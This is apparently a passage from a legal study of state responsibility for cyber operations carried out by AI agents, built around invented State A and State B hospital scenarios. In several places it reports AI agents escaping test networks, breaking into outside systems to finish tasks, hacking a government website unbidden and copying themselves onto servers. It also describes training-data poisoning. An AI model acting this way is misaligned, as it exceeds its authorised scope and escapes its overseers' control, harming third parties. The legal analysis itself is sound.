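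Some writers want a looser test for cyber operations because they think effective control makes it too easy for governments to avoid responsibility by using private hackers. Mačák suggests that a state that supplies hackers with malicious software and coordinates the choice of targets would probably meet the looser test of overall control but not effective control. He nevertheless defends the stricter test, since a looser one would also make unfounded accusations easier and could escalate disputes. He finds little evidence that states have accepted a special rule for cyberspace. The Court held in 2007 that the attribution rules do not vary with the type of wrong unless states have clearly agreed otherwise.

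The looser "overall control" test might not cover a technology company anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal confined it to groups with a military structure and kept a stricter standard for everyone else. The Commission's commentary leaves some room for argument because it treats the necessary degree of control as a matter for judgment in each case. A claimant can plead overall control as an alternative, but should not depend on it.

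### Finding the person behind the software

Article 8 applies to "a person or group of persons". A company qualifies, but under present law an AI agent does not, so the injured state has to find out who gave the agent its task and how that person was connected to the government.

Which rule applies can depend on who operates the agent. Suppose a private company offers an agent as an online service. If an official logs in and gives it a target, the official is the operator and Article 4 applies, even though the company built the agent and owns the machines. If the official asks the company's engineer to enter the same target, Article 8 applies because the engineer acted on instructions. If the engineer chose the target alone, the attack does not become an act of the state just because the government is a customer.

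The case is harder when an agent goes further than anyone asked. The Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions to private people generally does not assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A court should ask whether the unauthorised conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". In Mačák's example, a state hires a company to check the state's networks for weaknesses. If employees use their access to attack another state, that attack is not the hiring state's act.

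The result should be the same if the company's agent, rather than its employees, leaves the test network and attacks someone else. Attribution was straightforward in the UK AI Security Institute's incident because the institute's own staff ran the agents. Attribution would have been doubtful if a contractor had run the same test on lawful instructions. Governments may therefore be tempted to contract out risky testing, but they keep any duty they have to prevent the harm.

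If the state effectively controlled an operation, the conduct is still attributable to it even if the people involved ignored particular instructions. But the commentary excludes conduct that was only incidentally or peripherally associated with an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". A government could rely on that passage if officials had closely managed a contractor's attack on a criminal group and the autonomous agent had then attacked a hospital on its own.

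The commentary does not explain how these two passages apply to software. A sensible test would be whether the agent attacked the hospital as a means of completing its assigned task. If it did, the attack was part of the operation, even if no one wanted it. According to Just Security, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems to complete a narrow evaluation task, despite OpenAI's efforts to contain them. If a state had effectively controlled a run like that, it would struggle to describe the break-ins as peripheral. Nothing in the account suggests that the United States government controlled this run.

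### Servers, computing power, money and the off switch

A state that hosts a private operator may have considerable practical power over it, but most of that power does not amount to control of a specific operation.

Mačák notes that every state has some capacity to control what private people do on its territory, but that this does not make their acts its own. The same reasoning should apply to a government that owns the servers. Even owning the company that runs the agent is not enough. In one example the Commission gives, a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result.

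Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that the United States had determined the timing of the contras' offensives, because each one had followed a new infusion of American funds. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for the money, but said it did not follow that the United States had provided the money to start that offensive or had planned it. Similarly, an injured state might show that each wave of an agent's attacks followed a new government grant of computing time. It would still need evidence that officials had granted the time for those attacks and had directed them.

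The host state's ability to switch the system off gives the injured state a better argument, and the contra case contains a close parallel. A congressional committee had called the contras an independent force and said the United States' only element of control over them was "cessation of aid". The Court thought this showed a potential for control, but it wanted evidence that the United States had used it. It also noted that the contras had reportedly kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid.

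Article 8 concerns the relationship between the state and the operator, and a company that can rent servers elsewhere does not depend much on its host. The software itself depends on its host more completely than the contras depended on the United States, because it stops when its machines lose power, unless it has copied itself elsewhere. But Mačák cites a formulation by the lawyer Stefan Talmon under which a state must be able to control how an operation begins, proceeds and ends, and a host that can only shut the system down controls only the end.

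A state's power to cut off access to its servers is mainly relevant to whether it failed to stop the harm, unless officials use that power to direct the operation. A ministry would be doing so if, for example, it suspended the company's access until the company changed targets, then restored access for the new attack.

### The American programme for private cyber operations

Governments have begun to delegate cyber operations openly. In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which authorised companies would conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign cybercriminal groups. According to Just Security, the companies would act under federal control and oversight. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, but it prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to reach the threshold of a use of force or an armed attack.

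If the authorisation gives a company governmental authority under American law, Article 5 applies, and conduct that exceeds the authority is still attributable. If the company is only a contractor, a claimant has to examine each operation under Article 8. An official gives instructions by approving an attack on a named server, but licensing the company and reading its monthly reports is general supervision, which would probably fail the effective control test. The phrase "control and oversight" would help a claimant, but it describes the programme and does not prove what officials did in a particular attack.

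Just Security recommends that senior officials certify any AI system used in the programme, and that each system have real-time monitoring and a means of shutting it down. These sensible precautions would also make it easier to attribute an attack to the United States if federal officials did the monitoring and could redirect the agent during the attack. Unfortunately, the control test therefore gives a government that wants deniability a legal reason to supervise its contractors less closely.

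The programme also requires American officials to judge other states' links to private groups. A group is a permitted target unless it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction", and the intelligence agencies are responsible for showing any government connection. But under Article 8 a group can act for a state in one operation and for itself in the next. An American contractor could attack a group that counts as purely criminal under the memorandum while that group is carrying out a foreign ministry's instructions.

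Just Security cites reports that in June 2026 the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations with Anthropic's help. Attribution is simpler if the agency runs the model, because the agency is then the operator and Article 4 applies.

### Adopting the conduct afterwards

A state can make an operation its own even if it had no part in it at the start. The standard example is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which began on 4 November 1979. The occupiers took the staff hostage, and demands followed, including the extradition of the Shah (Röling, 1980, *Aspects of the Case concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff*).

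The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure of the embassy as an act of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini had earlier urged young Iranians to expand their attacks against the United States, but the Court held that this general call did not authorise the seizure. At that stage, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy and to end the occupation quickly. Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that this approval and "the decision to perpetuate" the situation turned the continuing occupation into an act of the state.

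Article 11 codifies this rule. The state must clearly and unequivocally acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, through either words or actions. Admitting that the conduct occurred is not enough, and praising it generally isn't either. A state can also accept responsibility for conduct that it opposed and regrets. A minister who wants to apologise for an attack launched from government servers should therefore be careful with phrases like "we take full responsibility".

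A government that is warned about a harmful agent and could stop it, but leaves it running, has normally failed to act rather than adopted the agent's conduct as its own. An injured state might call this a decision to perpetuate the attack. But in the first days of the embassy crisis, Iran also knew what was happening and did not end it, and the Court treated this as a failure to act. The Court found adoption only after Iran had made the occupation its policy. Silence or bureaucratic delay can hardly be clear and unequivocal adoption, especially if the government keeps denying that the agent is its own.

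More active conduct could amount to adoption under Article 11. A government might announce that the agent will keep running until the other state lifts sanctions, or take over the agent's account and continue the attack. In the second case, its officials would be carrying out the attack themselves, so Article 4 would cover everything they did from then on. Article 11 would be useful for covering the earlier conduct. The Commission saw good reason to give adoption retroactive effect where it is unequivocal and unqualified. An arbitral tribunal had done so when it held Greece liable for a breach of contract that Crete began before becoming part of Greece and that Greece then endorsed and continued.

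### Chircop's proposal

Control is hard to prove and adoption is rare, so some injured states will be unable to attribute an operation to the state that hosted it. In *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* (2018), Luke Chircop proposed instead that a cyber operation should be attributable to a state that failed to exercise due diligence to prevent it.

The proposal would help most where nobody can identify the operator. The injured state would have to show what the host knew and failed to do, but not who started the agent or on whose orders. The proposal would also remove the incentive to supervise contractors loosely, because a state could no longer avoid attribution that way.

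Chircop's rule is difficult to reconcile with the decided cases. The International Court of Justice separated Iran's failure to protect the embassy from the militants' seizure of it. In Bosnia's case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide but declined to attribute the genocide itself to Serbia, according to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). If Chircop's rule applied outside cyberspace, Serbia's failure would have made it responsible for committing genocide. Chircop confines the rule to cyber operations, but a rule specific to them needs support from state practice. Mačák considers a similar argument, that harbouring or supporting terrorists became a basis for attribution after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and finds no corresponding practice for cyber operations.

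The rule would also put a health ministry that was slow to patch its servers in the same legal position as one that had ordered an attack on a hospital. The injured state could then respond as if the host state had attacked it, which is the kind of escalation Mačák fears from a looser control test. It is also unclear why the first day of an attack should become the host state's act if its only failure came a day after the attack began.

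Compared with an ordinary claim for failure to act, Chircop's rule would lead to a more serious finding and perhaps more compensation. Neither seems a strong enough reason to treat carelessness as an attack. The rule is best understood as a proposal to change the law.

### The tenant and intruder variants

In the tenant variant of the invented case, the basic facts alone do not make the company's break-in State A's act. The ministry owned the machines, took rent and could have cut the company off, but none of this shows that it commanded the attack. State B would have to find out more about the relationship between the ministry and the company. The table, also invented, shows how further facts would change the result.

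| What B can prove | Ground | When the agent's conduct counts as A's |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry gave the company free computing time and knew it did offensive work | None; this is support without control | Never |
| An official told the company to get into the hospital network | Instructions, Article 8 | From hour 0 |
| The ministry hired the company to test A's own network, and the agent went on to attack the hospital | Instructions exceeded, Article 8 | Probably never, unless the attack was incidental to the job |
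| Officials decided when the attack began, what it targeted and when it would end | Effective control, Article 8 | From hour 0, even if the agent ignored a limit |
| At hour 30 a minister announced that the agent would keep running until B made a concession | Adoption, Article 11 | From hour 30, and arguably from hour 0 |

If the adoption in the last row applies retroactively from hour 0, B can claim its whole loss. Otherwise, B has to rely on A's failure to act to claim the losses before hour 30.

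In the intruder variant, B cannot attribute the break-in until it learns who the intruders are. If they are contractors following A's instructions, the break-in is A's act. If they work for a third state, A is only the host, and B has an attribution claim against that third state.

A might have left the agent running until hour 60 because its security service wanted to watch and trace the intruders. Deliberately letting the attack continue looks more like adoption than mere delay does. But A would have been treating the agent as somebody else's, which is the opposite of acknowledging it as its own. B would claim that A had no right to gather intelligence while the attack was harming a hospital.

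## Which obligation the system's conduct breached

If State B proves that the agent's break-in was State A's own act, it still has not proved that the act was unlawful, because states do many things to foreign computers, such as spying, that no rule clearly forbids. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, international law largely does not address peacetime espionage, apart from special rules such as those protecting embassies. B therefore has to identify an obligation that A owed it and show that the agent's conduct breached it. The main candidates are A's duties to respect B's sovereignty, to stay out of B's affairs, to refrain from force against B, and to respect the human rights of the people A's conduct affects.

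B can rely on these obligations only for conduct that it can attribute to A. If a tenant or an intruder acted alone, B has to argue instead that A failed to prevent the harm.

### Respect for sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory, including over the computers there. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation can violate sovereignty on two grounds, as Tsvetelina van Benthem notes in a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*. It can infringe the state's territorial integrity, for example by wrecking machines in its territory, or it can interfere with or usurp inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. The second ground does not require physical damage.

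Severe destruction clearly violates a state's sovereignty, but according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, states have not agreed on a threshold for subtler effects. According to Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to a state's computers as a violation, while most Western states follow the Tallinn Manual and require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions.

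Stuxnet infected computers in several countries besides Iran but did no damage there. On the French view, merely entering those computers violated the countries' sovereignty. New Zealand, which says that not every unauthorised intrusion is a violation, would probably disagree.

The Tallinn Manual records agreement that a state violates sovereignty if its operation has the prohibited consequences, even if it did not intend them.

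### Whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace

The United Kingdom does not accept that international law has a rule making a cyber operation unlawful just because it violates sovereignty. In speeches by its attorneys general in 2018 and 2022, and in a 2021 submission to a United Nations expert group, it said that no such rule had yet formed in customary law. On this view, sovereignty is the principle behind rules such as non-intervention, and a claimant has to prove a breach of one of those rules. Kurosaki links the position to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, whose non-destructive intrusions into foreign networks would be open to legal challenge under a rule on sovereignty.

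The American position is less clear. In a 2017 memorandum, the Defense Department supported the British view, but the government later moved away from it. In its 2021 national position, the government accepted that cyber operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but did not commit to an independent rule on sovereignty.

Kurosaki argues that both governments have left their own AI infrastructure poorly protected. They now describe AI systems as strategic assets, yet the most serious threats to those systems may cause no visible damage. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the original keeps working. States that require harmful effects for a violation therefore would not treat the theft as one. The theft is not an intervention either, because it does not force the government to change any decision.

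Data poisoning raises a similar problem. An attacker corrupts the data used to train a model so that the model learns hidden malicious behaviour. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. The damage might not appear for months or years. Until it does, a government that considers an intrusion unlawful only if it has harmful effects would struggle to call the poisoning unlawful, and without an unlawful act it cannot take countermeasures. It could still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or indict the hackers.

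The argument gives London and Washington a good reason to want a rule against unauthorised access, but it does not show that the rule already exists. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving that way, and the African Union's position represents 55 states. But he acknowledges that a majority alone cannot make custom, because the practice of the states most affected also matters, and some of those states regularly enter foreign networks. He answers that a breach does not weaken a rule if the offender denies the conduct, as China did over the theft of American government personnel records, instead of claiming a right to it. That is true, but a government that denies a break-in may only be trying to avoid blame.

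The dispute could also limit what B can plead. If B has said for years that no rule on sovereignty exists, A will cite those statements against B.

### Non-intervention

States widely accept that the rule against intervention applies in cyberspace, but it prohibits only coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice gave as examples a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy.

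International law has no agreed definition of coercion. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual requires an act designed to make a state do something, or refrain from something, against its will. On the minority view, it is enough to deprive the state of control over the matter, and Australia takes a similarly broad view. If a ministry disables B's hospitals until B lifts sanctions, this is coercion on either definition. If it disables them without demanding anything, B probably needs the broader definition. The United Kingdom relies on non-intervention because it rejects the rule on sovereignty, and it interprets non-intervention broadly. In the 2022 speech, Attorney General Suella Braverman said that shutting down hospital computer systems could breach the rule on non-intervention if the operation was coercive.

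For its conduct to count as intervention, the state must also intend to coerce. In the Australian Army Research Centre's analysis, Stuxnet was an intervention against Iran because its makers wanted to stop Iran from running its enrichment programme. If it had accidentally disrupted enrichment in another country, it would not have been an intervention there. Lawfare similarly argues that the rule presupposes a deliberate act, which is missing when algorithms distort another country's public debate without any government directing them.

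A claim of intervention depends on the state's purpose in using the system. If a ministry sends an agent to coerce B, the agent's choice of method does not excuse the ministry. According to the Tallinn Manual, the ministry can breach the rule against intervention even if the operation fails. But if it never meant to put pressure on B, the claim fails, however much damage the agent did.

### Force

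Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* explains that to count as a use of force, an operation must have scale and effects comparable to those of armed force, whatever means it uses. Causing aircraft to crash by attacking air traffic control would qualify, but merely entering a network would not.

It is less clear whether operations that cause no physical harm breach the prohibition on the use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that a growing number of states would count disabling networks or deleting data as force if the effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would include severe economic harm, such as sabotage of a banking system. Buchan thinks this goes too far because the rule is about violence. He would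 also exclude minor incidents, although other lawyers say the prohibition has no minimum threshold. To judge seriousness, he would look at how long the attack lasted, what it hit, which weapons the attacker used and how much damage they did.

Whether the state must also have intended to use force is disputed.

### Human rights duties

The patients have rights of their own, and B may be able to bring a claim on their behalf if a treaty binding both states allows it. The rights most likely to be at issue in a hospital attack are those to life, health and privacy. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a fictional attack floods a state-run hospital's systems with traffic for two days during a pandemic, preventing people from getting their virus test results. Hackers also steal months of research data. The scenario examines human rights law alongside sovereignty, intervention and the use of force.

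A state does not owe every human rights duty to people abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state must respect the right to life of people in other countries whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The European Court of Human Rights is stricter. In *Duarte Agostinho*, a 2024 climate case, it refused to hold that a state owes duties to people abroad merely because its conduct affects them. A privacy claim may be easier. In *Wieder and Guarnieri*, a 2023 surveillance case, the Court held that British intelligence owed duties to two men living abroad because any searching and use of their communications would have happened in the United Kingdom. By analogy, patients in B could argue that A interfered with their privacy on its own territory if the agent copied their records to the ministry's servers and staff examined them there.

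The claimant does not always have to prove intention. The Committee considers that a state can violate the right to life by causing a foreseeable and preventable death.

### Harm that nobody intended

In September 2026, news organisations reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. A private company ran the agent, so the incident did not by itself make any state responsible. Van Benthem uses this and similar incidents to ask what would happen if, without its operators' knowledge, a state's own defensive system did the same to another state. She asks in particular whether the obligations that protect sovereignty contain any subjective element, such as intent.

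Whether a breach requires intention depends on the obligation. The Tallinn Manual does not require it for a violation of sovereignty. For the prohibition on the use of force, sources disagree about the majority view. The Army Research Centre's paper says that lawyers do not generally regard intention as an element of the prohibition, while Buchan says that most commentators require it.

He identifies three versions of the requirement. Suppose A launches a missile at a target in B. On the narrowest version, A breaches the prohibition only if the missile hits that target. On another, which he finds the most popular, A must intend to use force against B, but still breaches the prohibition if the missile hits the wrong building there. On the broadest, A need only intend to use force against somebody, even if the missile lands in a third state. On all three, a surveillance program that accidentally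 wipes a hospital's data is not a use of force.

Buchan rejects all three versions. Their supporters often cite the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American pilots hit because they had outdated maps. China did not expressly allege a breach of Article 2(4), supposedly because the United States had not meant to attack China. Buchan points out that China did say it had been attacked, and called the incident a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter.

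This evidence is weak on both sides. China invoked its sovereignty and the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic relations, and neither Russia nor Iraq specifically mentioned the prohibition on force. Other disputes do not settle the point either. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of using force in the Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria pleaded an honest belief or reasonable mistake about who owned the territory, but the Court did not rule on the plea. After the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that the attack was deliberate and, even if mistaken, grossly negligent.

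Recent government statements on cyber operations give Buchan better support. He finds none that makes intention or negligence a condition, and both Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". However, much of this evidence is only that states did not mention such a condition, and a 2012 American statement listed intent among the factors to consider.

Buchan would instead limit responsibility through causation. A state would be responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state could have foreseen. This is stricter than a negligence test, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible if the harm was foreseeable. If a state planted a program like Stuxnet in a closed network and a technician accidentally let it out, Buchan would hold the state responsible for the damage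 elsewhere, because such programs foreseeably escape. He would not hold it responsible if a surveillance drone crashed in freak weather after a good forecast.

In March 2026 Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, made a similar argument about cyber operations generally. Marques argued that if nobody can reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, the question of what its operators intended may have no answer, so lawyers should look at effects, causation and foreseeability. Marques seems to leave states less room when an outsider has tampered with the system. Buchan would excuse a state that was reasonably confident in the system's training and security, but Marques considers data poisoning so well documented that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might excuse the state.

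The Army Research Centre's paper is stricter than either. It treats an operation with sufficiently serious effects as a use of force even if those effects result from a programming error or an unforeseen interaction. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic is more lenient, at least about self-defence. He has tentatively suggested that a state that immediately reacts to what it honestly and reasonably believes is an attack does not break the law if it is mistaken. The United States took a similar position after shooting down the Iranian airliner, and several governments appeared to agree.

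To see how these views differ in practice, suppose State A patrols its coast with armed underwater drones that can fire without human approval.

- The drones have a flaw, mistake two passing warships for attackers and sink them. On the Army Research Centre's view, this is a breach. For Buchan it is a breach only if a reasonable state would have foreseen the error. On Milanovic's approach, A has a defence if it trained and tested the drones reasonably, and it should have to prove that it did.
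- A rival poisons the drones' training data, and they fire on a third state's cruise ship. If the poisoning happened before A tested them, A will have to explain why its tests missed it. If it happened afterwards and A's security was reasonable, Buchan would probably excuse A, while Marques would want to know whether the method was already familiar. The rival may be responsible too, if it could foresee the attack.
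- A's drones meet another state's drones and examine them with sonar. The other drones jam the sonar, A's drones fire warning shots, and the other drones sink them. Neither government planned a fight. But states now know that such machines are likely to meet, so it is difficult to call the escalation unforeseeable or to defend a failure to test for it.

States could adopt a more cautious standard for armed systems. Before deployment, they would have to show very high confidence in a system's performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against a rival system. Such checks would probably have prevented all three accidents, but nobody has shown that the law already requires them.

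A state therefore has a weak defence to most of these claims if it says only that it did not foresee what its agent would do. Buchan and Marques ask what a reasonable state would have foreseen, and the answer has changed quickly. Buchan discusses software that a state sends to copy data but that decides by itself to delete the data or shut down networks. He believed the technology was not yet that advanced. By October 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. A government that gives a similar agent internet access today can hardly say it could not have imagined a break-in, though it may still be able to say that about a particular chain of consequences.

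### The break-in at the hospital

In the ministry variant of the invented case, B has attributed the break-in to A but still has to show what the agent did inside the hospital network. The €40 million in losses does not establish which obligation A breached. The table shows how the answer changes with additional invented facts.

| What the agent did | Sovereignty | Non-intervention | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
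| Copied patient records and left the network working | Breach only if unauthorised access is enough | No | No |
| Disabled the network, which the ministry had not intended | Breach on the view of most states that accept the rule | No | Doubtful without physical harm |
| Disabled the network because the ministry wanted B to change its foreign policy | The same | Breach | The same |
| Disabled equipment and killed patients, which the ministry had not intended | Breach if the rule exists | No | Breach on Buchan's view if the deaths were foreseeable; no breach if intention is necessary |

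B's best claim is usually that A violated its sovereignty, because B can prove a loss of functionality without proving what the ministry wanted. If the hospital is public, B can add that the agent interfered with a governmental function. A might reply that private companies run hospitals too, so medical care is not inherently governmental. B would have a stronger argument if the attack also stopped the hospital from carrying out a public duty, such as testing people for a dangerous virus.

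Evidence that patients suffered physical harm would help B prove force. On Buchan's approach, foreseeability then has two parts. Anyone can foresee that disabling a hospital may hurt patients, so the dispute would be over whether a reasonable state would have expected this agent to attack a hospital at all. If the ministry had told it to break into foreign networks and find valuable data, a reasonable state probably would have. A would have a better case if the ministry had given the agent office work on a network that seemed securely closed.

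The conduct of the UK AI Security Institute's agents probably breached none of these obligations. Their attempts failed and caused no known harm, so they were not comparable to armed force. There is also no sign that the United Kingdom wanted to coerce another state. A government that treats unauthorised access as a violation of sovereignty would have to show that an agent entered a computer on its territory, and the British government would reply that no such rule exists. If the harmful code the agents tried to spread had disabled a foreign ministry's computers, most states that accept the rule would probably have seen a violation, even though nobody at the institute intended it.

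## The duty not to let territory or infrastructure be used for harm

State A can be responsible even if its denial is true, because it also owes State B a duty of due diligence over what other people do from its territory and machines. If B relies on that duty, A has to explain what its officials knew and what they did about it, and proving that the agent belonged to somebody else does not help A much.

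### The Corfu Channel case

The leading case concerns mines whose owner the International Court of Justice never identified. On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through Albanian waters in the strait between Corfu and Albania. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 sailors and damaged the *Saumarez* beyond repair. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 mines. The Court held that this sweep violated Albanian sovereignty.

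In its claim against Albania, Britain first suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but it offered no evidence and barely pursued the point. It then argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them in collusion with Albania. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen ships load mines, but the Court found his uncorroborated account insufficient to prove so serious a charge. Albania's counsel suggested that Greece might have laid them but admitted having no proof. Finally, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them, which Albania denied.

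In April 1949 the Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, without deciding who had laid the mines. It concluded from indirect evidence, including the close watch Albania kept on the channel, that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. It refused to presume that knowledge just because the mines were in Albanian waters.

Since Albania knew of the danger, it had to warn shipping in general and the approaching warships in particular. The Court derived this duty partly from considerations of humanity and the freedom of maritime communication. It also relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, call this obligation the "Corfu Channel" principle. Albania did nothing to warn the ships. The Court reasoned that it had enough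 time to do so even if somebody had laid the mines only the night before, because the Albanian authorities knew of the ships' approach almost two hours before the first explosion.

So Albania could have lost even if it had proved that it neither made nor laid the mines. Its defence depended on its claim that it did not know about them. The host of a harmful AI agent is in a similar position, because something dangerous is on its territory, the owner may be unknown, and the host may be able to prevent further harm. But the host has one advantage over Albania, since traffic leaving a busy server may look ordinary until somebody complains, while anyone who sees a ship laying mines knows what they are for.

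### What a claimant has to prove

The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applied the principle to cyber operations in two rules. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or infrastructure under its governmental control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such an operation. A claimant therefore has to prove that:

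- the operation used the state's territory, or infrastructure under its governmental control;
- the operation was contrary to a right of the injured state;
- the consequences were serious;
- the state knew of the operation or should have known; and
- the state failed to take feasible measures against it.

The words about governmental control matter for machines abroad, since a ministry's server room at home is already on the state's territory. Some governments have adopted similar wording in the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. China's 2021 position covers "ICT facilities, data and information under the control of its government". In 2020 the Czech Republic referred to a legal obligation to act against harmful activities conducted through infrastructure under a state's "governmental control". Denmark refers to infrastructure under a state's "effective control". Denmark's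 phrase concerns control of the machines, whereas the effective control test for attribution concerns control of the operation.

If intruders take over a server that State A's health ministry rents in another country, these wordings could make A answerable along with the country where the server is located. They also make "we did not control the system" a poor reply to this kind of claim, because A's control of the servers is enough for the duty to apply, even if A had no control over the agent.

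International law has no agreed threshold for serious harm. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Czech Republic does not require physical damage. It would include interference with critical infrastructure, and gives serious consequences for medical facilities as an example. A hospital network that loses €40 million in sixty hours should qualify under either view.

Most of the governments that describe the duty in detail say it covers what a state should have known (constructive knowledge) as well as what it actually knew. Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic reject a general duty to monitor networks. The African Union and Austria repeat the Court's warning that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an operation it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once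 the state was aware.

The Court's warning has less force when the government owns the machines. A state cannot inspect all the traffic in its territory without intruding on its population, but a ministry can log what leaves its own servers. If the ministry keeps no logs, or nobody reads them, its claim that it could not have known is harder to accept. This argument concerns what a reasonable ministry would notice and does not create a presumption that every ministry knows what its servers are doing.

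Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the duty requires a state to do anything before it has reason to know of a particular operation. CCDCOE describes due diligence as an obligation of conduct that does not include a duty of prevention. Austria, however, expects a state to maintain at least the basic infrastructure and capacity needed to act with care. On this view, a government that has nobody to receive a warning may already be at fault when one arrives. Costa Rica mentions basic protective measures, such as cybercrime laws and a computer emergency response team.

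The duty is an obligation of conduct, so a state that takes reasonable measures does not breach it even if the attack continues. Costa Rica adds that even a careless state does not breach the duty unless the harm occurs.

### Software with no author behind it

A state that hosted an agent might argue that software has no legal obligations, so nothing it does can be "contrary to the rights" of another state. Some official texts seem to support this. Australia refers to a state that is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory, and the African Union and a 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts use the same phrase. In the law of state responsibility, an internationally wrongful act is an act of a state. If these texts use the phrase in that sense, the duty does not cover a criminal gang's attack on a hospital, let alone an attack that no person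 chose.

The African Union values due diligence partly because non-state actors often commit harmful acts. The Czech Republic says that the duty applies in particular to the acts of private individuals. Austria gives the example of a criminal group that encrypts a state's foreign ministry files and demands a ransom. The injured state traces the attack to another state's territory but cannot clearly attribute it to that state, which refuses to investigate. Austria considers that state in breach of the duty.

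Coco and de Souza Dias note that most, but not all, acts contrary to other states' rights are internationally wrongful. For private attackers, the Tallinn Manual's experts asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out itself. That test works reasonably well for software. If A would have violated B's sovereignty by disabling the hospital network, then A must not knowingly let an agent do so from its servers, whoever started the agent.

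The test works less well if the right depends on intention. As the previous section explained, A breaches the rule against intervention only if it means to coerce B. If nobody had a purpose in attacking the hospital, it is unclear whose intention a court should examine. B should therefore rely on a right that depends on effects, such as sovereignty. Governments that do not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace, such as the British government, would have trouble naming the right that an aimless but destructive agent infringed, unless the damage was comparable to a use of force.

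A might also point out that the duty concerns territory that somebody "uses", which seems to require a user. There will nearly always be one, because somebody started the agent, even if they did not choose the hospital as its target. Whoever laid the mine that hit the *Saumarez* did not choose that ship either, since a mine explodes under any ship that touches it. That leaves an agent that copied itself onto the servers after its original task had ended and that nobody is now running. Costa Rica's description of due diligence seems to cover this case, because it applies "irrespective of the author or source of the harmful act". Coco and de Souza Dias similarly refer to harms "regardless of who or what caused them".

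Neither text discusses self-copying software, so they are weak evidence of how a tribunal would decide. But the purpose of the duty leads to the same result. The right belongs to B, and A did wrong by leaving a known danger on its servers. A's officials have the same reason to act whether or not a person is directing the agent.

### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

B can avoid the argument about wrongful acts by relying on a different duty, to prevent significant harm across borders. This duty goes back at least to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal declared that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. In 2001 the International Law Commission set out the modern version in its articles on preventing transboundary harm, which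 are separate from the ILC Articles on state responsibility. The prevention articles require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least minimise the risk of it.

The duty to prevent harm applies even if nobody is doing anything unlawful, and the smelter was a lawful business. The duty also starts earlier than the one under the Corfu Channel principle, which requires B to show that A knew or should have known of the act itself. A may have to act once it can foresee a serious risk, before any particular attack begins.

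In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. It described the standard of due diligence as stringent. What a state must do depends on how likely and severe the harm is, the available science and the state's own capabilities. Without waiting for a complaint, states have to regulate private activities, assess risks and, in suitable cases, notify and consult other states.

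By that reasoning, a state with leading AI companies might have to require them to test AI agents before giving them internet access, to monitor the tests, and to report escapes. A ministry that rents out computing power might have to find out what its tenants do with it.

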